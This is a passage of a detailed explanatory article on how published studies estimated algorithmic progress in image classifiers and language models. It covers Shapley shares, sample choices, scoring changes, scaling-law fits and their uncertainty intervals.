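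Part of the gap comes from the compute trend, which covers notable AI systems of every kind. Image classifiers may well have followed a slower one. The gap also arises because accuracy flattens as it nears its ceiling, so whichever factor is added last contributes little. The smaller factor therefore gets much more credit in the orders where it is added first, and averaging over the orders pulls the two shares closer together. The Shapley shares can be nearly equal even if compute grew considerably faster than algorithmic efficiency.

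The table of Shapley shares has no intervals, but the log share gives an idea of how uncertain these percentages are. Compute's log share is 38 percent if the true doubling time for algorithms is 3.55 months, the fast end of its interval, and 82 percent if it is 25.4 months, the slow end. The Shapley shares depend on the same coefficients, so a difference of a few points between two rows of the table means very little.

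### Compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress

Erdil and Besiroglu also divided the algorithms' share into better use of compute and better use of data. Of the 65 percent credited to algorithms from AlexNet to ResNet-50, about 60 percentage points come from better use of compute and 5 from better use of data. From AlexNet to ViT-e, the figures are 36 and 6. Across all the model pairs, better use of compute explains between four and eleven times as much of the improvement as better use of data.

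If this is right, vision researchers mostly found ways to save compute, and a developer with few images would have gained much less from their work. The central estimate clearly supports this, but the split depends on the year coefficient in the data term, whose interval includes zero. Within that interval, better use of data could have contributed nothing, or a good deal more than the table suggests.

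### How far the fit can be trusted

The main technical difficulty was that several quite different sets of coefficients fitted the data almost equally well. In 2 to 5 percent of the bootstrap runs, depending on the version of the model, a different set fitted best, which made the standard errors very large. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore advised against reading the standard errors as if the estimates followed a bell curve, and published intervals too. They also needed priors, assumptions made in advance about plausible values of the coefficients, to keep the fits stable.

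Most of the models date from the later years. The researchers would have preferred to estimate a separate level of algorithmic efficiency for each year, but they had too few early models and used a constant rate instead. They warned that their results don't show that the pace was constant. This limitation affects the AlexNet rows most. The formula would understate the part algorithms played in the improvement up to ResNet-50 if they improved unusually fast just after 2012, and overstate it if they improved slowly.

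The formula also assumes that all models from the same year have the same algorithmic quality, whoever made them. If the groups with the largest budgets also had the best methods, their models would do well partly because of those methods. But the formula could attribute their lead over other models from that year only to compute and data, so it would overstate the contribution of scale.

Erdil and Besiroglu checked whether the results depend on measuring accuracy in percentage points, which can understate gains near the top of the scale. Going from 98 to 99 percent halves the number of errors, while going from 50 to 51 percent barely changes it. They repeated the calculation in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which gives more weight to gains near the top.

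Changing the scale changed the algorithms' share by at most 1.4 percentage points in any pair, and no share by more than 2.4. In the invented example above, compute's share is 42 percent on either scale. The choice of scale therefore made little difference, but this comparison doesn't test the coefficients, because both calculations use the same fitted formula.

### A simpler regression on similar data

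Thompson and colleagues had analysed ImageNet results two years earlier and stressed how strongly progress depended on computing power. In their regression, compute explained 43 percent of the variance in performance. Adding a time trend, as a rough stand-in for better algorithms, explained another 12 percent. These figures seem to give compute a much larger role than an even split would.

Most of the contrast comes from the method. The 43 and 12 percent figures describe differences among all the models in the sample, whereas the Shapley shares describe the improvement from one named model to another. The two percentages also depend on the order in which the factors enter the regression. Later models tend to use more compute, so some of the variation could be attributed to either factor, and whichever enters first is credited with all of that shared variation. Thompson and colleagues entered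 compute first. Shapley shares avoid this problem by averaging over the possible orders.

The two studies are much closer on the rate of progress. In the simple regression, three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power, which is equivalent to computing power doubling about every 11 months. This supports the nine-month estimate only weakly, because the two datasets overlap and Thompson and colleagues measured computing power differently. They counted the operations in a single pass through the network here, which ignores how long each network trained. They also suspected that their time trend might describe ordinary models better than cutting-edge ones.

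Erdil and Besiroglu pointed out that their even split resembles the results of studies of linear programming, computer chess and SAT solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true. Those studies also found that software and hardware both mattered, with hardware generally slightly ahead. But an even split doesn't show how fast algorithms improved. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of ways to measure the returns to research, lists a doubling time of two years for SAT solvers and 6.3 years for linear programming, compared with nine months for vision. The SAT figure is a rough inference from the finding that algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware and the two-year doubling of Moore's law.

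### Would slower compute growth have left the algorithms' share intact?

Commenting on a forum copy of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one reader argued that if algorithms supply about half of all progress, a ban on training runs above the current size would at best double the time needed to reach a given level of AI. The reader reasoned that algorithmic research would continue because it uses many small runs.

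Another commenter objected that the shares aren't causal, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, which take compute. The study counts only the compute in each model's training run, so on this view it gives a lower bound on compute's contribution, and algorithmic progress would also stall if compute stopped growing. The first commenter replied that a ban on very large runs would leave compute for small experiments cheap and growing, and that researchers usually know from small tests how a method will perform in a big run. A third commenter thought large experiments probably matter to some extent and wanted a systematic analysis.

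The objection is a valid criticism of the method. The formula treats the year as an independent source of improvement and includes nothing about what researchers did in that year, so it can't predict what would happen if they had less compute. The data on the 124 models also can't show whether small experiments would be enough. The shares describe how the known improvement divides between the models' own inputs, and forecasts based on them have to assume that research continues much as before.

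### No later estimate for vision

The 2022 figures still appear to be the most recent of their kind for image classifiers. *Estimating Idea Production* used the nine-month doubling time as an input for 2012 to 2022 without recalculating it, and cautioned that such figures are coarse averages over many problems. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* used the same doubling time and interval (4 to 25 months) as one of four estimates of efficiency progress, with a weight of one-sixth. A rate for computer vision quoted in a recent publication may well be this same estimate, in which case its agreement with the 2022 study is not independent confirmation.

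## Choosing benchmarks and models for the language-model estimate

Ho and colleagues applied the vision study's approach to language models. Comparable results were harder to collect than for image classifiers. Language researchers didn't always use the same benchmark, and over the years they changed how they split text into tokens, what text they trained on and how they scored models.

The chosen sample gives an estimate that better algorithms doubled effective compute every 6.1 months. Other reasonable samples give central estimates of the doubling time between 1.7 and 5.8 months, and one gives no usable estimate.

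### Three old collections of text

Ho and colleagues used perplexity on three benchmarks. Two of them, WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, consist of Wikipedia articles and share a test set, but WikiText-103 has a much larger training set and vocabulary. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) puts the WikiText-103 training set at about 28,000 articles and 103 million tokens, and the test set at 60 articles and 246,000 tokens.

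Penn Treebank is much smaller. According to NLP-progress' *Language modeling*, a public list of benchmark results, the usual version has 929,000 words for training and 82,000 for testing. It looks quite unlike ordinary text because the researchers who prepared it put every word in lower case, replaced numbers with the letter N and removed punctuation. They also kept only the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with a single unknown-word marker.

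These benchmarks were chosen partly because language researchers have reported results on them through most of the period from 2012 to 2023, so early and recent networks can be compared on the same scale. Researchers still use them. The 2026 study of sparse models reports perplexity on WikiText-103, and *Sequential Functional Structured Tucker Compression for Large Language Model Attentions* (2026) uses WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank to check how much a model degrades when compressed.

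Ho and colleagues also chose perplexity because it converts directly into loss, which scaling laws predict. They could therefore fit a scaling law to published perplexities. To use exam scores, they would have needed a further assumption about how loss relates to the number of right answers.

Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts the next token, and doesn't directly test whether it can reason through a problem or follow an instruction. The study also leaves out post-training enhancements, which Ho and colleagues noted can greatly improve performance in programming and mathematics. Gains from better fine-tuning, or from prompting a model to write out intermediate steps, therefore count neither as compute nor as algorithms in the 60 to 95 percent figure. Studies of models from 2022 to 2025 mostly use exams and other tasks instead of perplexity.

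### From 226 papers to about 231 models

Ho and colleagues searched for papers that reported perplexity on any of the three benchmarks. They took about 410 models from the 226 papers they found, and tested 25 models themselves with a standard evaluation program. About 370 models had all four facts the formula needs: perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size. When a paper gave no parameter count, the researchers took it from another paper or a known model with the same design, or calculated it from the description of the network.

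The dataset includes several models from the same paper only if they used different benchmarks, differed drastically in size or used significantly different algorithms. For papers with ten or more models, the selection favoured those with the lowest perplexity and excluded minor variants. This selects each paper's successes, which would bias the trend only if researchers became more or less likely to report failures over time.

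They also excluded five types of model:

- retrieval models, which look up passages in a stored collection while they predict
- compressed or pruned models, which developers shrink after training
- models designed by architecture search
- distilled models, which learn by imitating another model
- cache models, which keep a record of recent words and raise the probability that they will appear again.

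The researchers expected these models to follow different scaling laws, partly because such methods can change the best balance between parameters and data. In the compression study, the perplexity of Llama-2-13B on WikiText-2 ranges from 4.9 to 14.2, depending on the method and how much it shrinks the model. All these versions come from one training run, but the formula would treat each as a separate, smaller model and underestimate its training compute. Ho and colleagues report no result with the excluded models included, so the effect of this rule on the doubling time is unknown.

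The analysis covers about 231 models, down from 370, and the paper isn't entirely clear about how the number fell. In the main analysis, the researchers kept at most three models per paper. They write in one place that this cap removed about 50 models and in another that it removed about 35. The 231 is probably the number after the cap, because the paper counts 103 transformers and 127 other models "after preprocessing", or 230 in all. However, the main text mentions the 231 before it describes the cap, which could mean that the cap reduced the number further, to about 180.

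Most of these models are small by current standards. Of those whose training compute is known, about 80 percent were trained with between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The upper end of that range is about one ten-thousandth of the compute used for the largest recent training runs. The sample therefore provides much evidence about research-sized models but very little about models near the frontier.

### Results with other samples and definitions

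The table shows how the doubling time changes with the sample and the definition of training data. The intervals come from refitting the formula to resampled data and cover 90 percent of the refits, or 95 percent in the four rows about tokens seen. The last column applies the log-share formula to the final doubling times, assuming that training compute doubles every six months, roughly the rate Ho and colleagues use.

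| Sample or definition | Final doubling time (months) | Interval (months) | First version (months) | Compute's log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: at most three models per paper | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 | 8.4 | 50% |
| Only models trained on the benchmark's training set but not its test set | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 | Not reported | 49% |
| Correction for vocabulary size | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 | 8.0 | 48% |
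| Correlation within papers included in the fit | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 | 8.1 | 43% |
| Data = tokens seen | 3.0 | 0.9 to 22.0 | 3.5 | 33% |
| Data = tokens seen, unknown epochs set to one | 1.7 | −7.3 to 20.2 | 9.1 | – |
| Data = tokens seen, with diminishing returns | 3.4 | 0.9 to 10.9 | 5.7 | 36% |
| Data = tokens seen, with diminishing returns, unknown epochs set to one | 5.8 | 2.4 to 16.4 | 9.2 | 49% |
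| Non-transformers only | Not reported | −11.7 to 8.0 | 8.8 | – |

(The published log share of slightly under two-thirds is higher than the 50 percent in the first row partly because it uses a slower rate of algorithmic progress, averaged over several statistical models.)

Every alternative estimate of algorithmic progress in the final version is faster than the baseline, so each would give compute a smaller log share. The intervals overlap heavily, so this is weak evidence of a bias. Still, these checks give no reason to think that the choice of sample exaggerated the importance of algorithms.

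The fourth column comes from the first version of the paper, which Ho and colleagues released in March 2024. Before the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference that year, they rechecked the data and corrected the errors they found. These corrections lowered the baseline from 8.4 to 6.1 months. As they noted, the change is well within the uncertainty they had already reported, but it is larger than the effect of restricting the training data, correcting for vocabulary or allowing for correlation within papers.

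It helps to check which version of the study a figure comes from, because Ho and colleagues' summary on Epoch AI's website still gives the older interval of 5 to 14 months. Epoch AI lists the study's code on GitHub as a public repository named lm-algorithmic-progress.

### Models from the same paper

Models from one paper usually share code, training data and tuning, so their results tend to be good or bad together. In the original collection, 14 models came from the paper on OPT, a family of language models released by Meta. Treating them as independent evidence would make the estimate look more certain than it is.

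The three-model cap is a simple way to limit this problem. As a check, Ho and colleagues dropped the cap and estimated the correlation between models from the same paper as part of the fit. The correlation was about 0.45, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly matched, and the doubling time fell from the baseline of 6.1 months to 4.5 months. They considered the two results consistent, but the shorter doubling time means a 6.3-fold gain in efficiency per year instead of 3.9-fold, a difference that would matter when extending the trend over several years.

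### Models that had already seen the text

A model trained on the test text can partly memorize it, which makes its perplexity too low. This problem is called contamination. If contamination became more common as developers began to train on huge collections of web text, later models would look more efficient than they were.

Ho and colleagues sorted their models by whether each had trained on the benchmark's training and test sets. About 2 percent had trained on neither, around 85 percent on the training set only, and the remaining 13 percent or so on both. When the researchers kept only the 85 percent, the doubling time was 5.7 months. So contamination doesn't seem to explain the measured progress, although the interval is wider than the baseline's and allows for a fairly large effect in either direction.

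Training on the benchmark's own training set is a separate problem, because that text closely resembles the test text and so gives a model an advantage over one trained on general web pages. Early models often trained on nothing else. According to the paper's appendix, most models in the dataset had pre-trained on larger collections. This is hard to reconcile with the 85 percent, unless many models in that group trained on the benchmark's training text as part of a larger collection or in later fine-tuning.

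The direction of the bias changed over time. When developers first moved to general web text, their models lost the advantage of training on articles similar to the benchmark's, which would make progress look slower. For example, the training data for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, left out Wikipedia. Later developers put Wikipedia back in, which would make progress look faster. In one comparison that Ho and colleagues cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a training set of fixed size lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59, a 32 percent reduction with no change in the algorithm.

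### What a negative doubling time means

The fit to non-transformers alone tests whether progress is visible without transformers, which spread through the field after 2017. Most of the 127 non-transformers are recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time. The best-known type is the LSTM (long short-term memory network). The test is more interesting because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress in efficiency to the change from LSTMs to transformers.

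The test cut the data roughly in half, and the 90 percent interval for the doubling time runs from −11.7 to 8.0 months. A negative doubling time means that efficiency fell. At −11.7 months, the compute needed for a fixed result would double every 11.7 months.

The interval is easy to misread because a doubling time close to zero means extremely fast change rather than little change. Very slow progress gives a very long doubling time, such as 200 months. If progress stops, the doubling time becomes infinite, and if efficiency then starts to fall slowly, the doubling time becomes a large negative number, such as −200 months.

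An interval from −11.7 to 8.0 months therefore includes refits in which efficiency rose at least 2.8-fold a year and refits in which it fell by half or more every year, but excludes refits in which it changed little. The data can't determine the rate, so the result doesn't show whether recurrent networks improved.

### What counts as training data

Early researchers often trained a model on the same small text many times. If a model is trained for 100 epochs (passes through the data) on the 929,000 training words of Penn Treebank, its data could count as 929,000 words or as about 93 million. Some papers in the collection report between 100 and 1,000 epochs.

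In their main analysis, Ho and colleagues counted each text once, however often the model read it. Hoffmann and colleagues, whose scaling law they used, had counted every token the model processed, including repeats. Counting repeats shortens the estimated doubling time from 6.1 to 3.0 months, which raises the yearly gain from 3.9-fold to 16-fold. The interval for the 3.0-month estimate is wide, from 0.9 to 22 months.

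A likely reason for the faster estimate is that the definition makes the early training sets look much bigger. The growth in data from early to late models is then smaller, so data explains less of the improvement and the passing years explain more. The smaller sample may also have contributed, since leaving out papers that don't report the number of epochs removed around 100 models.

To keep those models, Ho and colleagues also tried assuming that each had made a single pass over its training data. The doubling time was then 1.7 months, which would mean a gain of more than 100-fold a year. But the interval runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months, so efficiency fell in some refits, and the researchers found no statistically significant progress. They suspected the single-pass assumption, which is a poor guess for older models in particular because many of them trained for dozens or hundreds of epochs.

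Neither way of counting is quite right, because a model learns something from rereading a text, but less than from new text. Ho and colleagues cite evidence that the benefit drops significantly after about four epochs. Allowing for diminishing returns gives an estimate of 3.4 months if models with an unknown number of epochs are excluded and 5.8 months if they are included. Ho and colleagues kept the simplest definition for their main result, but acknowledged that a definition with diminishing returns would also be feasible.

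In the formula C ≈ 6ND, training compute depends on the number of tokens the model processes, so counting the data once understates compute 100-fold for a model that reads its data 100 times. For models that repeat their data, the baseline therefore measures savings in parameters and distinct text rather than operations. If early models repeated their data more than later ones did, the compute needed for a fixed result fell faster than the baseline suggests. The estimates of about three months also suggest a faster fall, but they are too noisy to show how much faster.

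### Changes in how researchers scored models

Perplexities from different papers are often hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. *Efficient Reasoning at Fixed Test-Time Cost via Length-Aware Attention Priors* (2026) lists two results for GPT-2 Large on WikiText-2, 19.44 and 16.44. They differ because of the stride, which is how far the evaluation program moves forward before it scores the next stretch of text. If the stride is as long as the model's input, the first tokens in each stretch have almost no earlier text to help predict them. A shorter stride makes the stretches overlap, so most tokens have plenty of context.

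Ho and colleagues estimated the effect of stride at around 10 percent at realistic settings. They noted that evaluators of larger models often choose longer strides to save compute, which raises perplexity. This would make later models look slightly worse and so understate progress.

Most of the other changes work in the opposite direction. Older models usually predicted whole words, while newer ones predict pieces of words, which are easier to guess. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 100. If the word is split into two pieces, the model could give each piece a probability of 1 in 10, and the probability of the whole word would still be 1 in 100. The perplexity per token would drop from 100 to 10, though the model is no better at predicting the text.

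Switching one pre-GPT-2 LSTM to word pieces lowered its perplexity by about 30 percent with the rest of the architecture unchanged. Ho and colleagues expected this kind of one-time effect to exaggerate progress from around the time of the first GPT models.

They tested whether vocabulary size affected the estimate by adding a term for it to the formula. The doubling time fell only from 6.1 to 5.5 months, and the formula predicted the results about equally well with or without the term. This is partly because most models on each benchmark use a similar vocabulary, typically about 10,000 tokens for Penn Treebank, 22,000 for WikiText-2 and 268,000 for WikiText-103. That similarity is reassuring for the sample as a whole, but it left few differences to test, so the result is weak evidence about the models that did change to word pieces.

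Perplexity also depends on how the test text is prepared. GPT-2's developers improved its perplexity on WikiText-103 by about 10 percent by removing odd spacing and other traces of the benchmark's original tokenization. Some researchers also let a model adapt to the test text during evaluation, which sometimes has an equally large effect. Ho and colleagues treated differences in both practices as random variation, but acknowledged that they would inflate the estimate of progress if the practices improved over time.

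#### Longer contexts

The main fit doesn't control for context length, which is the amount of earlier text a model can use for each prediction. Context length grew considerably over the period, and more context makes the next token easier to predict. Ho and colleagues made a rough calculation from published measurements of how loss falls with context length. They found that the yearly drop in loss from longer contexts may have been 10 to 60 percent as large as the drop from algorithmic progress.

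Whether that is a bias depends on the definition of algorithmic progress. Several recent innovations exist mainly to make long contexts practical, and Ho and colleagues were inclined to count the benefit as algorithmic progress. Someone measuring how efficiently models learn from text of a fixed length would want to exclude it. If the whole effect is included in the measured rate, removing it would lengthen the doubling time from 6.1 months to between about 7 and 15 months. With compute doubling every six months, compute's log share would rise from 50 percent to between 53 and 72 percent. The range is wide because the calculation is crude, but the upper end is a larger change than most of the alternative samples produce.

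#### Could changes in scoring explain the progress?

Ho and colleagues replied to these concerns by pointing out that, in their main estimates, a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10 percent. They thought it implausible that evaluation procedures could change enough from year to year to produce a reduction that large.

The reply works well against gradual drift. At 10 percent a year, perplexity falls 61 percent in nine years, and for drift to explain that, evaluators would have had to become more generous every year. The reply works less well against one-time changes. At the estimated rate, a 30 percent reduction from word pieces equals more than three years of progress, and the 32 percent reduction from adding Wikipedia and other good sources equals nearly four. These changes affected only some models, and the move to longer strides partly offsets them, so they probably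 don't explain most of the trend. But they could seriously distort a comparison between one early and one late model.

The sample also has few results from before 2017, so a handful of early models have a large influence on the estimated trend. Unlike with tokenisation or stride, it is not obvious which way this would bias the estimate. Having so few early results makes it harder to separate the effects of compute and algorithms, because researchers often introduced better methods and larger models at the same time.

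### When budgets depend on the quality of the methods

Collecting data on more models wouldn't remove every bias. The formula, like the one in the vision study, assumes that all models from the same date have the same algorithmic quality. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) examined what happens if laboratories differ in algorithmic quality and choose how much compute or data to use after seeing how well their methods work.

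Whitfill simplified the problem by looking only at data, which gives

ln L = ln B − β × ln D − γ × t − β × ε

L is the loss, D is the size of the training set, B is a constant and t is the number of years since the start. β measures how much additional data helps, and γ measures how much a year of progress helps. The last term, ε, measures how much better a laboratory's methods are than the average for that date. The rate of algorithmic progress is γ/β. Nobody can observe ε, so the fit has to leave it out.

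If laboratories with better methods also use more data, the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate of progress too low. The same error could inflate scale's share in the vision study. If these laboratories use less data, the error is reversed and the estimated rate of progress is too high.

Groups that train on more data could have either better or worse algorithms than other groups. A group with strong engineers may be good at both collecting text and designing algorithms. But a group with much better methods might already lead the field with a modest amount of data and see no reason to pay for more.

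To see how large the error could be, Whitfill ran simulations using the study's real training-set sizes and dates but made-up losses, with the true rate set at 45 percent a year. The fitted rate was 16.5 percent when the correlation between data and the quality of methods was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. These figures depend on how much the simulated laboratories differ, and Whitfill warned against taking the exact sizes too seriously.

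Whitfill also tentatively suggested that the published rate may be about nine times too high. β is about 0.37 in controlled experiments, where the method stays fixed and selection can't occur, but about 0.04 in the first version of the language-model study. If selection explained the whole gap, the 6.1-month doubling time would become about 55 months, and compute's log share would rise to around 90 percent.

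This is the weakest part of the argument. The value of 0.37 comes from a scaling law with a floor (the E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula), while Ho and colleagues' main formula has no floor. Formulas without one tend to give much smaller exponents. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of about 0.05 for compute from their own experiments, where selection wasn't an issue either, and Ho and colleagues' fit implies nearly the same value. Another explanation, from Ho and colleagues, is that most of their models fall in a range of compute where the two scaling laws are hard to distinguish using the data. Whitfill acknowledged that the results could differ for many reasons besides selection.

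The general objection remains, because a larger or cleaner collection of published models wouldn't show the direction of the bias. Whitfill proposes either running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or looking for outside events that changed laboratories' compute without changing the quality of their methods.

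## Estimating the rate of progress in language models and its margin of error

Ho and colleagues used the perplexities they had collected to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell between 2012 and 2023. Their preferred formula gives a halving every 6.1 months. Pooling it with a dozen other formulas gives 7.5 months, which they round to 8 in the abstract. The 90 percent interval around the pooled figure runs from 1.7 to 22.5 months, so efficiency could have grown anywhere from 1.4-fold to more than 100-fold a year.

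### A scaling law with a date in it

Ho and colleagues started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which the loss is a floor plus a size term (A/N^a) and a data term (B/D^b). They dropped the floor and made both terms shrink with the publication date as well:

L = (A/N^a) × e^(−p × t) + (B/D^b) × e^(−q × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, including fractions of a year. The constants p and q are the year effects. If q is 0.02, the data term is about 2 percent lower for a model published a year later with the same amount of training text.

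A and B have different values for each of the three benchmarks, because some texts are harder than others for any model to predict. The exponents a and b and the year effects p and q are the same for all three, which makes ten constants in total. The formula assumes that progress was steady throughout the period and multiplied effective compute by the same factor for small and large models.

Ho and colleagues left out the floor on the loss because they couldn't estimate it from their data. When they added one as a check, the estimate was about zero for WikiText-103 and slightly below zero for WikiText-2, which is impossible for a loss. The doubling time with the floor included was 5.4 months, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4 to 10.8 months, so leaving it out makes little difference to the estimated rate.

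The exponents barely changed either. This weakens the suggestion that they are so much smaller than the exponents from controlled experiments because the formula lacked a floor. But it is a poor test, because a formula with a floor of about zero is almost the same as one without.

### Ninety versions of the formula

Ho and colleagues compared fifteen structures for the formula. Some allow progress only in the use of parameters or only in the use of data. Others give each benchmark its own year effects, give transformers their own exponents, or let the exponents change over time. They fitted each structure with six strengths of regularisation, making 90 versions. Regularisation is a penalty that pulls constants towards zero unless the data support larger values.

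They ranked the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation. They removed one language model from the sample, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing model's loss. They repeated this for every model and averaged the squared errors. A formula with too many constants tends to do badly on this test because it fits the quirks of the sample.

They chose the formula above, which they call model 7. It explains about 91 percent of the variation in the held-out results. The table gives the lowest error for each of several structures across the six penalties, in the March 2024 preprint and in the final NeurIPS version.

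| Structure | Error in the preprint | Error in the final version |
|---|---|---|
| Model 7 (preferred) | 0.0486 | 0.0468 |
| Model 10: separate year effects for each benchmark | 0.0485 | 0.0422 |
| Model 13: separate exponents for transformers | 0.0501 | 0.0438 |
| Model 15: exponents that also change over time | 0.0486 | 0.0461 |
| Model 16: no algorithmic progress | 0.0631 | 0.0629 |
| Model 18: total compute instead of size and data | 0.7205 | 0.0554 |

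In the preprint, model 7 almost tied with model 10 for first place. Ho and colleagues preferred model 7 because it has fewer constants and gives one rate of progress instead of three. With the corrected data, it ranks eleventh of the fifteen. The final text still describes it as outperforming the models with varying exponents. That was true in the preprint, but model 7 no longer outperforms models 13 and 15.

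The differences are small in practice. Model 7's error of 0.0468 means that it typically misses a language model's perplexity by about 24 percent, compared with 23 percent for model 10. So it is still reasonable to choose model 7 for its simplicity, but not for the accuracy of its predictions.

The formula's error is about a third higher without year effects, which is good evidence that efficiency improved. The rate is much harder to determine, because a year of progress lowers perplexity by only around 10 percent, less than half the formula's typical error on a single model.

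### From the fitted constants to a doubling time

Ho and colleagues published these central values for the preferred formula, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

| | Size term | Data term |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | a = 0.083 (0.058 to 0.102) | b = 0.030 (0.020 to 0.050) |
| Year effect | p = −0.001 (−0.032 to 0.017) | q = 0.038 (0.017 to 0.082) |

With an exponent of 0.030, doubling the training text lowers the data term by 2.1 percent. With a year effect of 0.038, a year of progress lowers it by 3.7 percent. A year of progress is therefore worth nearly two doublings of the training text:

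0.038 / (0.030 × ln 2) ≈ 1.83 doublings a year

The same calculation for the size term gives almost nothing, and the sign is slightly negative:

−0.001 / (0.083 × ln 2) ≈ −0.02 doublings a year

Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so the yearly doublings of effective parameters and effective data sum to the doublings of effective compute. The total is 1.81 doublings a year, or one every 6.6 months.

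The published figure of 6.1 months is the median of 100 bootstrap refits. It differs slightly from 6.6 months because the doubling time depends on ratios of constants, and the median of many such ratios needn't equal the ratio of the central values.

Progress in the use of data alone might be worth less than the sum suggests, since a developer with more compute would spend it on both model size and text. Ho and colleagues checked this numerically. They found the best split between parameters and text for a given compute budget and for twice that budget, and noted how much the loss fell. Then they calculated how long algorithmic progress would take to lower the loss by the same amount. The median was again 6.1 months, with an interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months.

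### Better use of data or better use of parameters?

The data are not precise enough to establish that all the progress came from better use of data and none from better use of parameters, although the constants imply this if taken literally. The interval for p extends well to either side of zero.

The formula adds the two terms, and a published perplexity gives only their sum. For the smallest networks and training sets on WikiText-103, the fitted terms start at about 2.5 for size and 2.2 for data. If the data term shrinks by 3.7 percent a year and the size term stays the same, the loss falls by about 0.08 a year. It falls by about the same amount if the size term shrinks by 1.7 percent and the data term by 1.9 percent. Bootstrap refits produce different combinations like these, so when one year effect is higher, the other tends to be lower.

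Anson Ho later wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to parameters, while the result for compute was much more stable. The doubling time for effective compute is therefore the safer number to quote.

The doubling time depends partly on the split. If the exponents stayed at their central values, the evenly divided solution would give a doubling time of 9.9 months instead of 6.6. Ho and colleagues report that the sum p + q was positive in 94.9 percent of 1,000 refits, and conclude that the doubling time is always positive. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the sum was negative in about 5 percent of the refits, and the sign of the doubling time depends on p/a + q/b, not on p + q.

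### Newer models are also larger

The interval is wide mainly because developers introduced better methods and bigger budgets at the same time. If every new model is both later and larger, a fall in loss could come from better methods or from greater scale.

A simplified example with only a data term shows how much this matters. Suppose that training sets double every year and that the logarithm of the loss falls by 0.06 a year. The fall must equal b × ln 2, the benefit of the extra text, plus q, the benefit of better algorithms. Many combinations satisfy this:

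| Exponent b | Year effect q | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.011 | 1.2-fold | 51 months |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| 0.03 | 0.039 | 3.7-fold | 6.4 months |
| 0.02 | 0.046 | 10-fold | 3.6 months |
| 0.01 | 0.053 | 200-fold | 1.6 months |

All five rows predict the same losses for models that follow the trend exactly. The right row can therefore be identified only from models that depart from the trend, such as an early model trained on an unusually large amount of text or a recent one trained on very little.

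The sample contains few early models of any size, and early researchers rarely had large budgets. Small recent models are easier to train, but techniques for large models often do worse than older methods at small scale, as one participant pointed out in a forum discussion of Epoch AI's summary of the vision study, which used the same approach. A sample with many small recent models would then make algorithms look less important than they are.

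### Where the very short doubling times come from

The example also shows why the errors are lopsided. Calculating the rate involves dividing by the exponent b, so a small exponent gives a large rate. When b falls from 0.03 to 0.01, q rises only from 0.039 to 0.053, but the doubling time shrinks by three-quarters. If a random resample of the data makes extra text look nearly useless, the refit implies that matching one year of progress would take a huge amount of extra text.

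Model 18, which replaces size and data with total compute, is an extreme case, with an exponent of about 0.004 and a doubling time of only one to five months. Ho and colleagues rejected it because it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 training tokens as equal to one with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens. They also wrote that it predicts far worse than any other structure. That is consistent with its error of 0.72 in the preprint, but not with its error of 0.055 in the final version, which is lower than that of the structure with no algorithmic progress. The main reason to reject it is therefore its unrealistic treatment of size and data.

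The next table converts the published doubling times into total gains over nine years, roughly the period from 2014 to 2023.

| Doubling time | Which estimate | Gain per year | Gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 months | Pooled, lower limit | 130-fold | 10^19-fold |
| 3.3 months | Preferred formula, lower limit | 12-fold | 7 billion-fold |
| 6.1 months | Preferred formula, median | 3.9-fold | 210,000-fold |
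| 7.5 months | Pooled, median | 3.0-fold | 22,000-fold |
| 11.3 months | Preferred formula, upper limit | 2.1-fold | 750-fold |
| 22.5 months | Pooled, upper limit | 1.4-fold | 28-fold |

If the compute required halved every 1.7 months, a result that took 10^18 FLOP in 2014 would have taken less than one operation in 2023. If it halved every 3.3 months, the same result would have taken about 140 million operations, fewer than AlexNet needs to process a single image. Neither amount is enough to train a language model.

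Ho and colleagues say in a footnote that there is reason to be sceptical of these lower limits, which they report for transparency. The footnote refers to a fuller discussion but omits the section number. The slow end of the interval has no comparably absurd consequence, so there is more reason to discount the fast end, though the published interval doesn't reflect this.

### How the estimate changed between versions

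The table compares the preprint with the final version. Doubling times are in months.

| | Preprint, March 2024 | Final version, NeurIPS 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred formula, median | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Preferred formula, 90% interval | Not reported | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Preferred formula, 95% interval | 4.5 to 14.3 | 2.4 to 14.8 |
| Pooled formulas, median | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| Pooled formulas, 90% interval | Not reported | 1.7 to 22.5 |
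| Pooled formulas, 95% interval | 1.5 to 17.6 | 0.9 to 24.6 |

Ho and colleagues label their intervals inconsistently in the final paper. They call the range from 1.7 to 22.5 months a 95 percent interval in the results section but a 90 percent interval in an appendix. In the abstract on the NeurIPS page, they round it to 2 to 22 months and also call it a 90 percent interval. Elsewhere they give a wider range, 0.9 to 24.6 months, for the same pooled estimate. The matching wide range for the preferred formula is almost identical to one they describe as running from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile. The wider ranges are therefore almost certainly the 95 percent intervals, and 1.7 to 22.5 months is the 90 percent interval.

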